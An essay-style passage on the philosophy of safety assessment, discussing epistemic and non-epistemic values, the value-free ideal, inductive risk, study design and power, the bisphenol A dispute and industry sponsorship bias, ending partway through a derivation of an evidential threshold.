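# How value judgements shape the selection and interpretation of safety evidence

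## Safety claims, evidence and two kinds of value

A safety assessment of a food additive, a bridge, a drug or an AI system is an organised attempt to estimate how likely it is to harm people and to judge whether that likelihood is low enough. Estimating the likelihood looks like ordinary science, but judging whether it is low enough also seems to require moral and political views. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how far these two tasks can be separated, and about whether the scientific one is free of such views.

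Aspartame, an artificial sweetener used in diet drinks, chewing gum, yogurt and toothpaste since the 1980s, is a convenient first case. In July 2023 the expert committee that advises two United Nations bodies on food additives (JECFA) reaffirmed that a person can safely consume up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day. According to its joint press release with the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), a 70 kg adult would need to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed this limit, depending on how much aspartame each can contains and assuming they consume none from other food.

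JECFA's verdict on aspartame has three parts. The first is an estimate of what the studies show about cancer, and JECFA concluded that the evidence of an association in humans is "not convincing". The second is the standard behind that judgement, the level of evidence at which the committee would have changed the limit. JECFA found "no sufficient reason" to change it, but the press release does not specify what would have been sufficient. The third is the decision to leave the limit at 40 milligrams.

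Another committee could have accepted the same estimate and, without misreading the data, decided otherwise because it applied a different standard. It might have held that limited evidence linking something people drink every day to liver cancer was reason enough to lower the limit until better studies were available. World Health Organization officials did ask for better studies, with longer follow-up and randomized trials.

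On the same day, IARC classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", the third highest of its four levels. This does not contradict JECFA's assessment, because the two bodies assess different things. IARC identifies hazards, meaning anything able to cause harm. JECFA estimates risk, which also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is at the exposures people actually have. *Aspartame* (2023), from the Irish food safety authority (FSAI), makes the same distinction, explaining that IARC assessed how strong the evidence is that aspartame could cause cancer, while JECFA assessed the risk to the public from its use in food.

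Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five common technical meanings of "risk". The standard one in professional risk analysis is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. Somebody therefore has to supply a measure of badness before calculating the risk, though using a count such as the number of deaths to stand for badness can make that step easy to overlook.

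Safety evidence is any observation, test result or argument offered for or against a claim that something is safe. For aspartame, it included peer-reviewed papers, government reports and studies that companies or agencies ran for regulatory purposes. An evaluator can make two kinds of error with such evidence. A missed hazard is declaring something safe when it is not, and a false alarm is declaring something unsafe, or withholding approval, when it is safe. Statisticians would call these errors "false negatives" and "false positives", but which label fits which error depends on whether the hypothesis under test is "this chemical causes cancer" or "this chemical is safe". With drugs, either error can kill, because patients may die from side effects the evaluator missed or from lack of a treatment that would have saved them.

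More data reduces these errors but rarely removes them. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent. Five more of them get cancer, an increase that can't be distinguished from chance variation. His rule of thumb is that epidemiologists can reliably detect only increases of about 10 per cent or more over the background rate. If a disease affects one person in ten, a chemical could therefore cause it in one extra person in every hundred without being detected. A lack of convincing evidence of harm supports a safety claim less strongly than convincing evidence of harmlessness, and an evaluator who has only the former must decide whether it is enough.

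### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

Philosophers usually say that values could guide that decision, but they use the word loosely. In *An Introduction to Values and Science*, Elliott and Richards describe values as concepts that reflect our ideals, preferences or goals. Most of the literature sorts values into two kinds.

An epistemic value is a quality that people prize because they think it indicates truth or knowledge. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the classic list in 1977: a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. Elliott and Korf explain in *Values in Science* that Kuhn called these values rather than rules because two scientists can accept the whole list and still disagree about how well a theory does on each item, or which item matters most. Suppose a toxicologist has measured tumour rates at six doses and wants to draw a curve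 through the points. A wiggly curve would fit them more closely, but a straight line would be simpler. She has to trade accuracy against simplicity, and so far her choice involves no moral or political values.

A non-epistemic value is a moral, political, economic or personal view of what is good or bad. For example, someone may believe that public health matters more than a company's short-term profit. Even if that belief is a very good one, it is not evidence of whether a sweetener causes tumours.

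Epistemic values are mostly criteria for choosing between theories, while non-epistemic values are mostly beliefs or attitudes about what is desirable. These are two of the four meanings of "value" that Elliott and Korf find in the philosophy of science. The other two are a causal influence on scientists and the desirable thing itself. Eric Winsberg, one of the philosophers they discuss, counts only preferences over outcomes as values, so he denies that "epistemic values" are values.

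A more serious doubt is whether the line between the two kinds is sharp. Helen Longino, a philosopher who works in the feminist tradition, argued in 1996 that a preference for simplicity or for consistency with accepted theory is often not politically neutral. She suggested comparing it with a preference for novelty, or for theories that admit many different kinds of thing. Someone who always favours consistency with accepted theory will tend to preserve any bias the field already has. Phyllis Rooney argued that people's other commitments influence how they apply even values that look epistemic, and that many values fall in a "borderlands" between the two kinds.

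Daniel Steel tried to preserve the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values by defining epistemic values as those that help scientists reach the truth, while allowing that the same quality may do so in one setting and not in another. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, replies that this distinction is clear in principle but that working scientists cannot apply it in practice, since they do not know in advance which qualities will lead them to the truth. That seems right, but some cases are still clear. A sweetener's profitability is not evidence that it is harmless, even if it is an open question whether simplicity is evidence of truth in toxicology.

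### Discovery, justification and the value-free ideal

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which covers how questions and hypotheses arise, from the context of justification, which covers how well the evidence supports them. A toxicologist may study a sweetener because her daughter drinks a lot of it or because a ministry is funding the work. On the standard reading of Reichenbach, neither reason bears on whether the sweetener caused the tumours in her rats.

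The value-free ideal builds on this separation. Under this ideal, non-epistemic values may guide what scientists investigate and what people later do with the results, but only epistemic values may guide the judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim. Most writers now use the formulation given by Heather Douglas, the ideal's most influential critic. It says that in evaluating and accepting results, scientists should keep their judgements "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". As she has noted, the name is misleading because the ideal excludes only some values from only one part of science.

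Under the value-free ideal, reviewers may choose to assess aspartame because so many people consume it, and a government may later ban it for its own reasons. But the reviewers' finding that the evidence of an association with cancer is not convincing must rest only on the studies.

Accounts of the value-free ideal differ on which stages of research it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* follows the sociologist Max Weber, writing in 1917, in dividing research into four stages: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting or rejecting an answer, and applying it. Its version of the ideal covers both middle stages. Elliott's version is narrower, covering the assessment of whether a hypothesis is justified, and gathering evidence can resemble choosing what to study. This difference matters in safety work because it leaves unclear whether the ideal covers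 decisions about how long a study runs and how many animals it uses.

The ideal was a mainstream position in the decades after the Second World War, though it always had critics. C. West Churchman in 1948 and Richard Rudner in 1953 argued that nobody can accept a hypothesis without weighing how bad it would be to be wrong, a consideration now called inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi defended the ideal against Rudner within a few years. In 1982 Ernan McMullin set out the separate roles for epistemic and other values that the modern version of the ideal relies on. Longino's work from 1990 onwards and Douglas's from 2000 then turned most specialists against the ideal.

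Defenders of the value-free ideal had strong reasons for it. Nazi Germany condemned relativity because its inventors were Jewish, and the Soviet Union sentenced the biologist Nikolai Vavilov to death for theories of heredity that did not fit official doctrine; he died in prison. A more common danger is probably a sponsor, such as a tobacco or drug company, that wants a particular answer. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, lists three original arguments for the ideal: it protects the integrity of science, it respects people's freedom to apply their own values when they use the results, and it preserves public trust. He thinks its critics have not answered these arguments satisfactorily. Hansson adds the practical argument that people with very different aims need a common stock of findings, which they could not share if each finding reflected somebody's view of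 its consequences.

Hansson also notes that science puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a new phenomenon exists, which keeps the shared body of scientific knowledge reliable. But it would not be rational for a regulator to wait for that much proof before acting on signs of danger, nor, in his view, would it be easy to defend morally. Safety decisions therefore draw on scientific data but often need a different standard of proof.

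### Do, must and should

Arguments about the ideal tend to run together three questions: whether non-epistemic values do influence safety assessment, whether they must, and whether they should.

Whether values do influence science is a question for historians and sociologists. In a well-known example from the study of human evolution, feminist anthropologists argued in the 1980s that the evidence did not settle whether hunting or gathering had mattered more. They argued that their colleagues saw hunting as men's work and had favoured it because of assumptions they brought with them. If that is correct, values did influence the science, but it does not follow that the influence was justified. A defender of the value-free ideal can say that the anthropologists should have suspended judgement until the evidence came in. Elliott reports Justin Biddle's answer that gaps in evidence are so common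 that scientists who always waited would get little done. In safety assessment, waiting also isn't neutral, because the product either stays on sale in the meantime or is kept off the market.

The "value-neutrality thesis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, holds that scientists can, at least in principle, gather evidence and accept theories without making non-epistemic value judgements. Whether this is true may vary by field. Wilholt (2025), in *Degrees of Value-Ladenness and Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, compares toxicology with physics. When Robert Boyle measured the pressure and volume of trapped air in the seventeenth century, his figures stayed within 1 per cent of the curve he proposed. Physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN announced the Higgs boson only once the probability of chance alone producing so strong a signal had fallen to 0.0000003. Agricultural researchers,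 by contrast, settled for a probability of 0.05, partly because repeating a field trial generally means waiting a year.

Wilholt's explanation is that physicists can often shut out the causes that do not interest them. They can then meet any sensible demand for both reliable and timely results, without having to choose between missing an effect, reporting a false one and waiting a long time. A toxicologist cannot isolate causes in a living rat in the same way. If she works faster or reduces one kind of error, she has to accept more of another error or a longer delay, and the evidence cannot determine how much of one to accept for less of another. Wilholt concludes only that this one source of value judgements is smaller in physics, not that physics is value-free. Most safety evidence is more like the toxicologist's rat studies than the physicist's experiments on trapped air.

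Whether scientists can avoid using non-epistemic values is a separate question from whether they should. Even if these values are unavoidable, it could still be worth keeping them to a minimum, as Stamenkovic argues, much as surgeons wash their hands even though no hand is ever sterile. Karliuk (2025), in *What is the value free ideal*, would also keep the value-free ideal, as a constraint on when scientists may resort to non-epistemic values. Even if scientists could exclude such values entirely, Douglas would object to their doing so whenever the evidence left room for error, because scientists share everyone's duty not to harm people through negligence or recklessness, and a false statement about a poison can harm people.

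Part of the trouble is that "influence" can mean several things. Zina Ward, whose analysis Elliott and Richards recommend, separates four ways in which values can bear on a scientific choice. Suppose an assessor asks for a second rat study before approving a sweetener. Concern for children may be the reason she has in mind. It may also be a good reason for the request, whether or not she thought of it. Her upbringing may have caused her to make the request without her noticing. And the request will affect things people value, such as the manufacturer's income. Someone who defends assessors by saying they can refrain from consulting their moral views is talking about the reasons they have in mind, while a critic who says that the danger to children justifies a second study is talking about good reasons, so both could be right.

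### One ideal or several

In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus among specialists that the value-free ideal is untenable, though new defences keep appearing. In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, Elliott, himself a critic, proposes treating the ideal as a family of positions rather than accepting or rejecting it as a whole. These positions differ in which values they exclude, what in science they want kept free of those values, and what kind of ideal they propose. The last difference matters because an ideal can be a state to reach, a direction to move in, or a working rule for researchers, and an objection that defeats one of these may not defeat the others.

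In an earlier draft of the chapter, Elliott arranged some of these positions on something close to a continuum, from strict to lenient. At the strict end, the physicist Percy Bridgman and the chemist Michael Polanyi may have wanted scientists to choose even their basic research on scientific promise alone. Douglas's formulation is in the middle. The most lenient version excludes social values only from the assessment of how much evidence there is for a claim. Douglas, the best-known critic of the value-free ideal, accepts this version and so counts as a supporter of the ideal in this sense. She holds that social values should not affect judgements of how strong the evidence linking a chemical to cancer is, but that they become relevant when scientists ask whether that evidence is strong enough.

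A single scale can rank positions only by which activities they would protect from value judgements. It cannot rank the view that a scientist's personal values should be excluded but those of the affected public admitted, because that view is neither stricter nor looser than Douglas's. "Continuum" therefore understates the variety of positions, which Elliott calls a "multiplicity".

Brown objects that social and ethical values either should play a role in the internal phases of science or should not, with no middle position. This fairly describes what philosophers have argued about since Rudner, but it is less useful to a food safety committee. The committee would need to know whether a prohibition on these values covers the choice of rat strain, the interpretation of an ambiguous tissue slide, or only the statement of how strong the evidence is.

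## How the choice of questions and tests decides what evidence exists

Researchers choose the rat strain before they have any results. They also decide in advance which hazard to look for, what to measure, how many animals or people to include, what to compare them with and how long to watch them, and they need funding. These decisions determine which effects a study can detect, yet most versions of the value-free ideal let moral, political and commercial aims guide at least some of them.

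### Which hazard, and at whose expense

*Inductive Risk and Regulatory Toxicology* (Hicks 2017) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has little or no data on the toxic effects of thousands of widely used chemicals. This lack of data leads to missed hazards where the law allows untested chemicals to be sold, but to false alarms where it requires proof of safety first, as it does for drugs.

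The EPA has responded by developing rapid tests that need no animals, and it is open about having chosen this research to protect health and the environment. An industry estimate says its established first round of tests for hormone-disrupting chemicals costs about a million dollars and takes three years. One of the new methods, a model that scores chemicals for oestrogen-like activity, can replace part of that round. Researchers checked the model on 55 chemicals that earlier animal work had shown to be active. It gave 38 clearly positive scores, 6 negative scores and 11 low scores that were hard to interpret. The government team counted the 11 as hits, so it put the model's rate of missed hazards at 6 in 55, or 10.9 per cent. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, counted them as misses and got 17 in 55, or 30.9 per cent. Hicks points out that more precise scores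 would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much activity is worth worrying about.

Conventional animal tests are expensive. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* cites a 1996 figure of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats. Few besides governments and manufacturers can pay that. Manufacturers have good reason to test for the harms that regulators ask about but little reason to look for others, which makes missed hazards more likely. An academic toxicologist whose next grant depends on a striking finding has an incentive that makes false alarms more likely.

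### Significance, power and the size of the study

Suppose a toxicologist gives a chemical to 50 rats and keeps 50 others as controls. At the end, one control rat has a tumour and five exposed rats do. That is a fivefold difference, but it could be luck. To find out how easily luck could produce it, she can imagine that the chemical does nothing and that the same six rats would have had tumours in either group. She then works out how often a random division of the 100 rats would put at least five of the six in the exposed group. Writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to pick k animals from n:

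p = [C(50,5) × C(50,1) + C(50,6)] / C(100,6) ≈ 0.10

This is a one-sided Fisher exact test, meaning that it counts only results in which the exposed rats do worse. Toxicologists conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Here it is not, so a summary of the study might well report "no effect". With one tumour among the controls, she would have needed seven among the exposed rats to reach significance.

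The significance level is the rate of false alarms that a researcher will tolerate when the chemical is harmless. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the chemical raises the tumour rate from 2 to 10 per cent, a study with 50 rats in each group and a 5 per cent significance level has a power of about 32 per cent, so it will miss the hazard about two times in three. Raising the level to 10 per cent increases the power to about 47 per cent but doubles the tolerated rate of false alarms. With the same test and number of rats, the researcher can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

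Douglas argues that setting the significance level requires a view about consequences. In her example of dioxins, which are toxic industrial by-products, too many false positives lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, and too many false negatives lead to underregulation, which harms people's health. She concedes that most researchers don't weigh these consequences and instead follow the tradition of their field or the default in their software. A fixed convention does stop people from adjusting the level once they have seen the result. But the 5 per cent convention limits only the rate of false positives. The rate of false negatives depends on how many animals are tested, and therefore on how much someone was willing to spend.

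Using more animals reduces both errors. If the toxicologist had used 100 rats in each group and found 2 tumours and 10, the proportions would be the same but p would be about 0.017, and she would report an effect. Small effects are much harder to detect. Douglas notes that testing 50 rats at each dose cannot reveal that a chemical gives cancer to one extra rat in every hundred, a laboratory equivalent of Hansson's undetectable lung cancers. By the usual approximation, a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent would need about 3,000 rats in each group. At the price Douglas quotes, testing a single dose would cost about $90 million. Nobody is likely to run such a study, so the published record will contain no evidence of effects this small, whether or not they exist.

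A missed effect can also raise a legal limit. Toxicologists who assume that a poison has a threshold look for the highest dose at which exposed animals do not differ significantly from controls. They usually space their doses a factor of ten apart, so one false negative can make the "safe" dose ten times too high.

### How little a clean record may establish

Sometimes a series of trials produces no failures. If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the largest failure probability that would still produce no failures at least 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

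If 300 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 cases among a million users. The true rate is probably lower, but if the drug caused liver failure in one patient in 200, a trial of this size would still find no cases about 22 per cent of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 requires 30,000 patients with no liver failures.

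The rule also assumes that the people in the trial resemble the people who will use the product. Researchers often leave out pregnant women, the very old and patients who take several other medicines. They may do this to protect those people, or because a uniform group gives cleaner data. Either way, the trial will miss harms that occur only in the excluded groups, so a decision to protect people during the trial can expose them to those harms afterwards.

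### Comparators, outcomes and length of follow-up

A company that tests its drug against a competitor's has to choose the competitor's dose. A low dose makes the company's own drug look more effective, and a high one makes its side effects look milder. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007) covers 192 trials of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. The conclusions favoured the test drug in 49 per cent of the trials and the comparator in 15 per cent. Weak comparators would produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that anyone picked them, since newer drugs may really be better.

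In 189 of those trials the researchers reported only surrogate outcomes, meaning measurements such as cholesterol level that stand in for what patients care about, such as heart attacks. Surrogates change quickly, so trials that use them are cheaper and a good drug reaches patients sooner, but these trials miss any harm the surrogate does not track. In toxicology the choice of outcome can also produce false alarms. Retha Newbold, a biologist who studied hormone-like chemicals, had no doubt that they have effects at low doses, but in *Are EDCs Blurring Issues of Gender?* (2005) she asked whether those effects are adverse. A laboratory that treats every measurable change in a cell as damage will classify some harmless substances as harmful.

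Animal studies also have a comparator problem, because control animals that are supposed to be unexposed may have been exposed. EHN's *Exposed*, a news investigation, reports that the biologist Patricia Hunt twice found her control mice contaminated with bisphenols that had leached from their plastic cages. If the controls have already had a dose, the difference between the groups shrinks and the study can miss a real effect.

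In the dioxin studies that Douglas discusses, researchers dosed rodents for two years, close to a natural lifespan, and then looked for tumours. A 90-day study would be far cheaper and would let a manufacturer sell sooner, but it would miss most cancers that take a long time to develop. Waiting can also harm patients, though, if the product is a medicine they need now.

### The bisphenol A dispute

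The long argument over bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of polycarbonate plastic and of the resin that lines food cans, involves several of these choices. BPA leaches into food in small amounts, and chemists have known since 1936 that it mimics oestrogen. The early safety studies used large doses. Even the lowest, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, had adverse effects, so the EPA divided it by 1,000 to get a reference dose of 50 micrograms. Vom Saal and Welshons (2006), in *Large effects from small exposures*, write that nobody tested whether such doses left animals unaffected until their own laboratory at the University of Missouri did in 1997. Their group gave pregnant mice 2 or 20 micrograms per kilogram a day and reported enlarged prostates in the male offspring.

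Extrapolating from high doses is reasonable if more of a poison always does more harm. Myers, Zoeller and vom Saal (2009), in *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity*, argue that this isn't true of chemicals that behave like hormones, because these can have effects at low doses that high-dose experiments do not predict. If that is right, a standard study that starts at high doses cannot detect the hazard, however careful the laboratory is.

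Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, sorted the published animal studies by funder. Of the 115 low-dose studies published by December 2004, 94 reported significant effects. More than 90 per cent of the government-funded studies reported such effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Vom Saal and Welshons counted 11 industry-funded studies.

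Vom Saal and his colleagues blame the design of the negative studies, especially the choice of animal. Several laboratories had used a strain called the CD-SD rat, which vom Saal and Welshons describe as insensitive even to potent oestrogenic drugs. A rat that hardly responds to oestrogen will hardly respond to a weak oestrogenic chemical such as BPA, even if that chemical affects people. Researchers can check for this problem by including a positive control, a group of animals that receive a chemical known to cause the effect. If those animals respond and the BPA animals don't, the result is some evidence that BPA lacks the effect at that dose. If neither group responds, the experiment is uninformative. In two industry-funded mouse experiments from 1999, the positive controls did not respond, but the researchers still concluded that BPA had no effect. A large industry-funded rat study from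 2002 had no positive control at all. That study prompted an expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program to advise laboratories to choose animals based on their responsiveness, "not on convenience and familiarity".

Tyl (2009), who directed the rat study, offers a different explanation in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*. She points out that manufacturers tend to pay for the large standardised studies that regulators require, while universities run small exploratory ones. Her study had 30 animals of each sex in each group and generation, whereas the Missouri group found enlarged prostates in groups of six or seven males. Two larger studies (the mouse experiments of 1999) failed to reproduce that finding. Some exploratory studies injected or implanted BPA, although people swallow it and the gut and liver inactivate more than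 95 per cent of an oral dose before it reaches the general circulation. As for the rat strain, she had seen rats from the same supplier respond to oestrogen in another study.

Tyl attributes the split in results between funders to the types of study they funded. Her one example that separates funding from study type is a guideline study of BPA in rats, paid for by Japan's health ministry, in which researchers found no effects at low doses. This counts against the idea that industry money explains the whole split. But it doesn't show that the design could detect such effects, because vom Saal and Welshons list the Japanese study among those without a positive control.

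Tyl later ran a mouse study with oestrogen as a positive control, and the mice did respond to it. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2009) objects that they responded only at a high dose. BPA is typically about a thousand times weaker than oestrogen, so mice this insensitive could not have been expected to show low-dose effects of BPA. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* (2011) rejects the charge of insensitivity and suggests that BPA does no harm at low doses. It adds that the Missouri laboratory has closed its mouse colony, so nobody can now check whether those mice were unusually sensitive or the original result was a fluke.

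The count by funder cannot show who is right about BPA. Unresponsive animals would explain the industry's negative results, and small groups would explain some of the academic positives, even if everyone reported their results accurately. Regulators still disagree. The European Food Safety Authority has since reviewed academic studies alongside guideline ones and cut its tolerable intake by a factor of 20,000, a change that Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment opposed. Vom Saal, Antoniou and colleagues (2024), in *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies over the 20,000-Fold Lowering*, side with the European authority, while Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024), in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, call for criteria to decide which studies a risk assessment may rely on.

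### Sponsors and publication

Tobacco gives a more lopsided result than plastics. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the industry tie was the only factor that still predicted the conclusion.

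These authors were all reviewing other people's research, so the design of the experiments cannot explain the gap. The companies may have swayed their reviewers or hired people who already doubted the danger, and the data fit both explanations. The distinction makes little difference to a reader of the literature, because in both cases the industry's money increased the number of reviews that called passive smoking harmless.

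The broadest evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Together they cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness (95 per cent interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

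The evidence on safety is much less clear. Only four papers compared results on harms, and their ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large bias in either direction or none. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (2013), the review's previous edition found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms. Bero, the review's senior author, spoke of "definitive evidence" of bias in a press release that Medical Xpress published as *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). That is stronger than the review itself, which rates the quality of its evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

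Companies might get better results honestly, by dropping weak drugs early and paying only for trials of drugs likely to succeed. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the standard checks for bias, and the sponsored ones did better on blinding. They infer that the bias comes from something the checks do not cover. That could be the choice of comparator, dose or outcome, but it could also be honest selection of promising drugs. However, the written conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often (a ratio of 0.83). This counts against the honest explanation, because picking good drugs would not cause such a mismatch.

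More recent figures are consistent with either account. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. Both groups received industry money, so these figures can't show whether independent trials produce different results.

Selective publication can distort the evidence even when every study is sound. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the files of the US drug regulator, which had received the results of all 74 trials they examined. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. As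 a result, nearly all the published trials appeared to show that the drugs worked.

In academic toxicology the same filter probably works in the opposite direction, because journals tend to prefer findings of an effect to findings of none. If 20 laboratories test a harmless chemical at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is 64 per cent, and that laboratory will find it easiest to publish. This is another reason to be cautious about the finding that 94 of 115 studies on BPA were positive.

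### Whether values that only choose the question are harmless

The usual defence of letting values guide the choice of questions rests on the assumptions that choosing a question leaves the answer open and that anyone who dislikes the choice can study something else.

The first assumption is true of the world but not of the data. A company's choice of rat does not change whether BPA harms people, but if the company chooses a rat that cannot respond, its experiment will find no effect, except by chance. Similarly, a study of 50 animals at each dose is too small to detect one extra cancer in a hundred. The second assumption fails when the test costs millions and only the seller has both the money and a reason to spend it.

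A defender of the value-free ideal can answer that the finding "no significant increase in these rats at these doses" is true whatever the funder wanted, and that the mistake comes later, when somebody shortens it to "BPA is safe". This is fair, and scientists who state the limits of their studies avoid much of the trouble. But it does not help a committee that has to reach a verdict on the studies that exist. Such a committee could fully meet the narrower version of the ideal, which covers only the assessment of evidence, and still reach the verdict that a sponsor had arranged by deciding what to test. Whether this makes the sponsor's studies biased is a separate question, which for Wilholt depends on whether researchers broke the standards of their field to get the result they wanted.

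The philosopher Wendy Parker has proposed controlling the influence of values at the planning stage. Researchers and others would first agree openly on their moral and practical aims and translate these into technical requirements, such as which type of error to avoid even if the other becomes more likely. Researchers would then justify their decisions only by those requirements. For BPA, this might have produced a rule that a negative study counts only if its positive control worked, and that rule would have prevented much of the dispute.

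Barr and Bernhard, in *Project(ion) Management*, test the proposal on a hard case. In the 1970s only about 20 per cent of newborns with a rare lung condition survived on the standard treatment. By 1982 doctors had seen 80 per cent survive on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Researchers nevertheless ran a randomised trial of 12 infants, in which the odds of being assigned a treatment rose as that treatment succeeded. The one infant who died was on the standard treatment. Critics disputed this way of assigning treatments, so a second trial followed, designed to stop after four deaths. All four infants who died were on the standard treatment, but statisticians objected that the sample was too small. Researchers ended a third trial early, after recruiting 185 infants, because so many were dying, again mostly on the standard treatment.

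Barr and Bernhard argue that Parker's rule would have forbidden this last decision. The researchers stopped for a moral reason, to save infants, and they decided this during the research rather than while planning it. Parker could reply that a good plan includes a stopping rule, as the second trial's did. Barr and Bernhard answer that no plan can cover everything a study might turn up. That is true, but it matters more for some studies than for others. In a two-year rat study, researchers can fix nearly every choice in advance, and holding them to the plan does little harm, but in a trial where patients are dying, they need to be free to change the plan.

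## Why accepting a safety claim requires a judgement about the cost of error

Even a carefully planned study falls short of proof, so somebody has to decide whether its results are good enough. In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers argued that this decision requires a judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. If they were right, moral values help determine which scientific claims people accept, as well as which ones they investigate, and most versions of the value-free ideal are unattainable.

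### Rudner's argument

The best-known statement of the argument is six pages long. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, was dissatisfied with the usual case against value-free science. Critics had pointed out that scientists choose their problems for moral reasons and that, being human, they bring their prejudices to work. Defenders could reply that choosing a problem happens before the science begins, and that a perfect scientist would leave the prejudices at home. Rudner set out to show that even the perfect scientist has to make value judgements. His argument runs roughly as follows:

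1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner's two main examples come from factory quality control. One hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient. The other, which an inspector tests on a sample, is that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. Rudner thought we would demand much more evidence about the drug, because a mistake there could kill people. Suppose the inspector checks 60 buckles and finds no defects. By the rule of three, up to about 5 per cent of the batch could still be defective, which a belt maker may well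 tolerate. If she checks 60 vials of the drug and finds no lethal dose, the same limit applies, but no decent manufacturer would ship the batch, because up to about one vial in twenty could still be lethal.

Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project physicists required it to be, before they detonated the first atomic bomb, that the explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wondered, too, whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

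Rudner claimed that any adequate account of scientific method has to include a judgement about the consequences of error, whether or not the scientist notices making it. He left it to sociologists and psychologists to find out whether working scientists consciously weigh those consequences. Most toxicologists simply use the 5 per cent significance level, but that is no objection to his claim, because somebody chose that level. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook of the time to the effect that there is "nothing sacred" about it. He thought that scientists who make these decisions unconsciously or haphazardly leave part of their method "scientifically out of control".

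The philosopher C. West Churchman had already tied the amount of evidence required to the consequences of error in his *Theory of Experimental Inference* (1948), and Rudner named him as a forerunner, along with Russell Ackoff and the statistician Abraham Wald. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, finds earlier traces of the idea in medieval scholasticism and in Pascal. The phrase "inductive risk" came later, from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Hempel distinguished four possible outcomes. For a safety claim they are:

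| | The product is safe | The product is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator accepts it as safe | Correct approval | Missed hazard |
| The evaluator refuses to accept it | False alarm | Correct refusal |

A stricter rule for accepting safety claims, like a stricter significance level, makes accepting a false claim less likely but rejecting a true one more likely, and a looser rule does the reverse. Anyone who sets the rule therefore needs some view of how serious each error is compared with the other.

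### The evidential threshold

We can state Rudner's idea exactly using algebra. Let p be the probability that a product is safe, given all the evidence. This is not the p-value of a significance test. Let M be the cost of a missed hazard and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose for now that correct verdicts cost nothing.

If the evaluator accepts the product, she incurs M whenever it is unsafe, so her expected cost is (1 − p)M. If she refuses it, she incurs F whenever it is safe, so her expected cost is pF. Accepting is the better choice when

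(1 − p)M < pF

Adding pM to both sides gives M < p(M + F), so she should accept when

p > M / (M + F)

The right-hand side is the evidential threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of M to F. An evaluator who thinks the two errors are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5 and will accept anything that is more likely to be safe than not.

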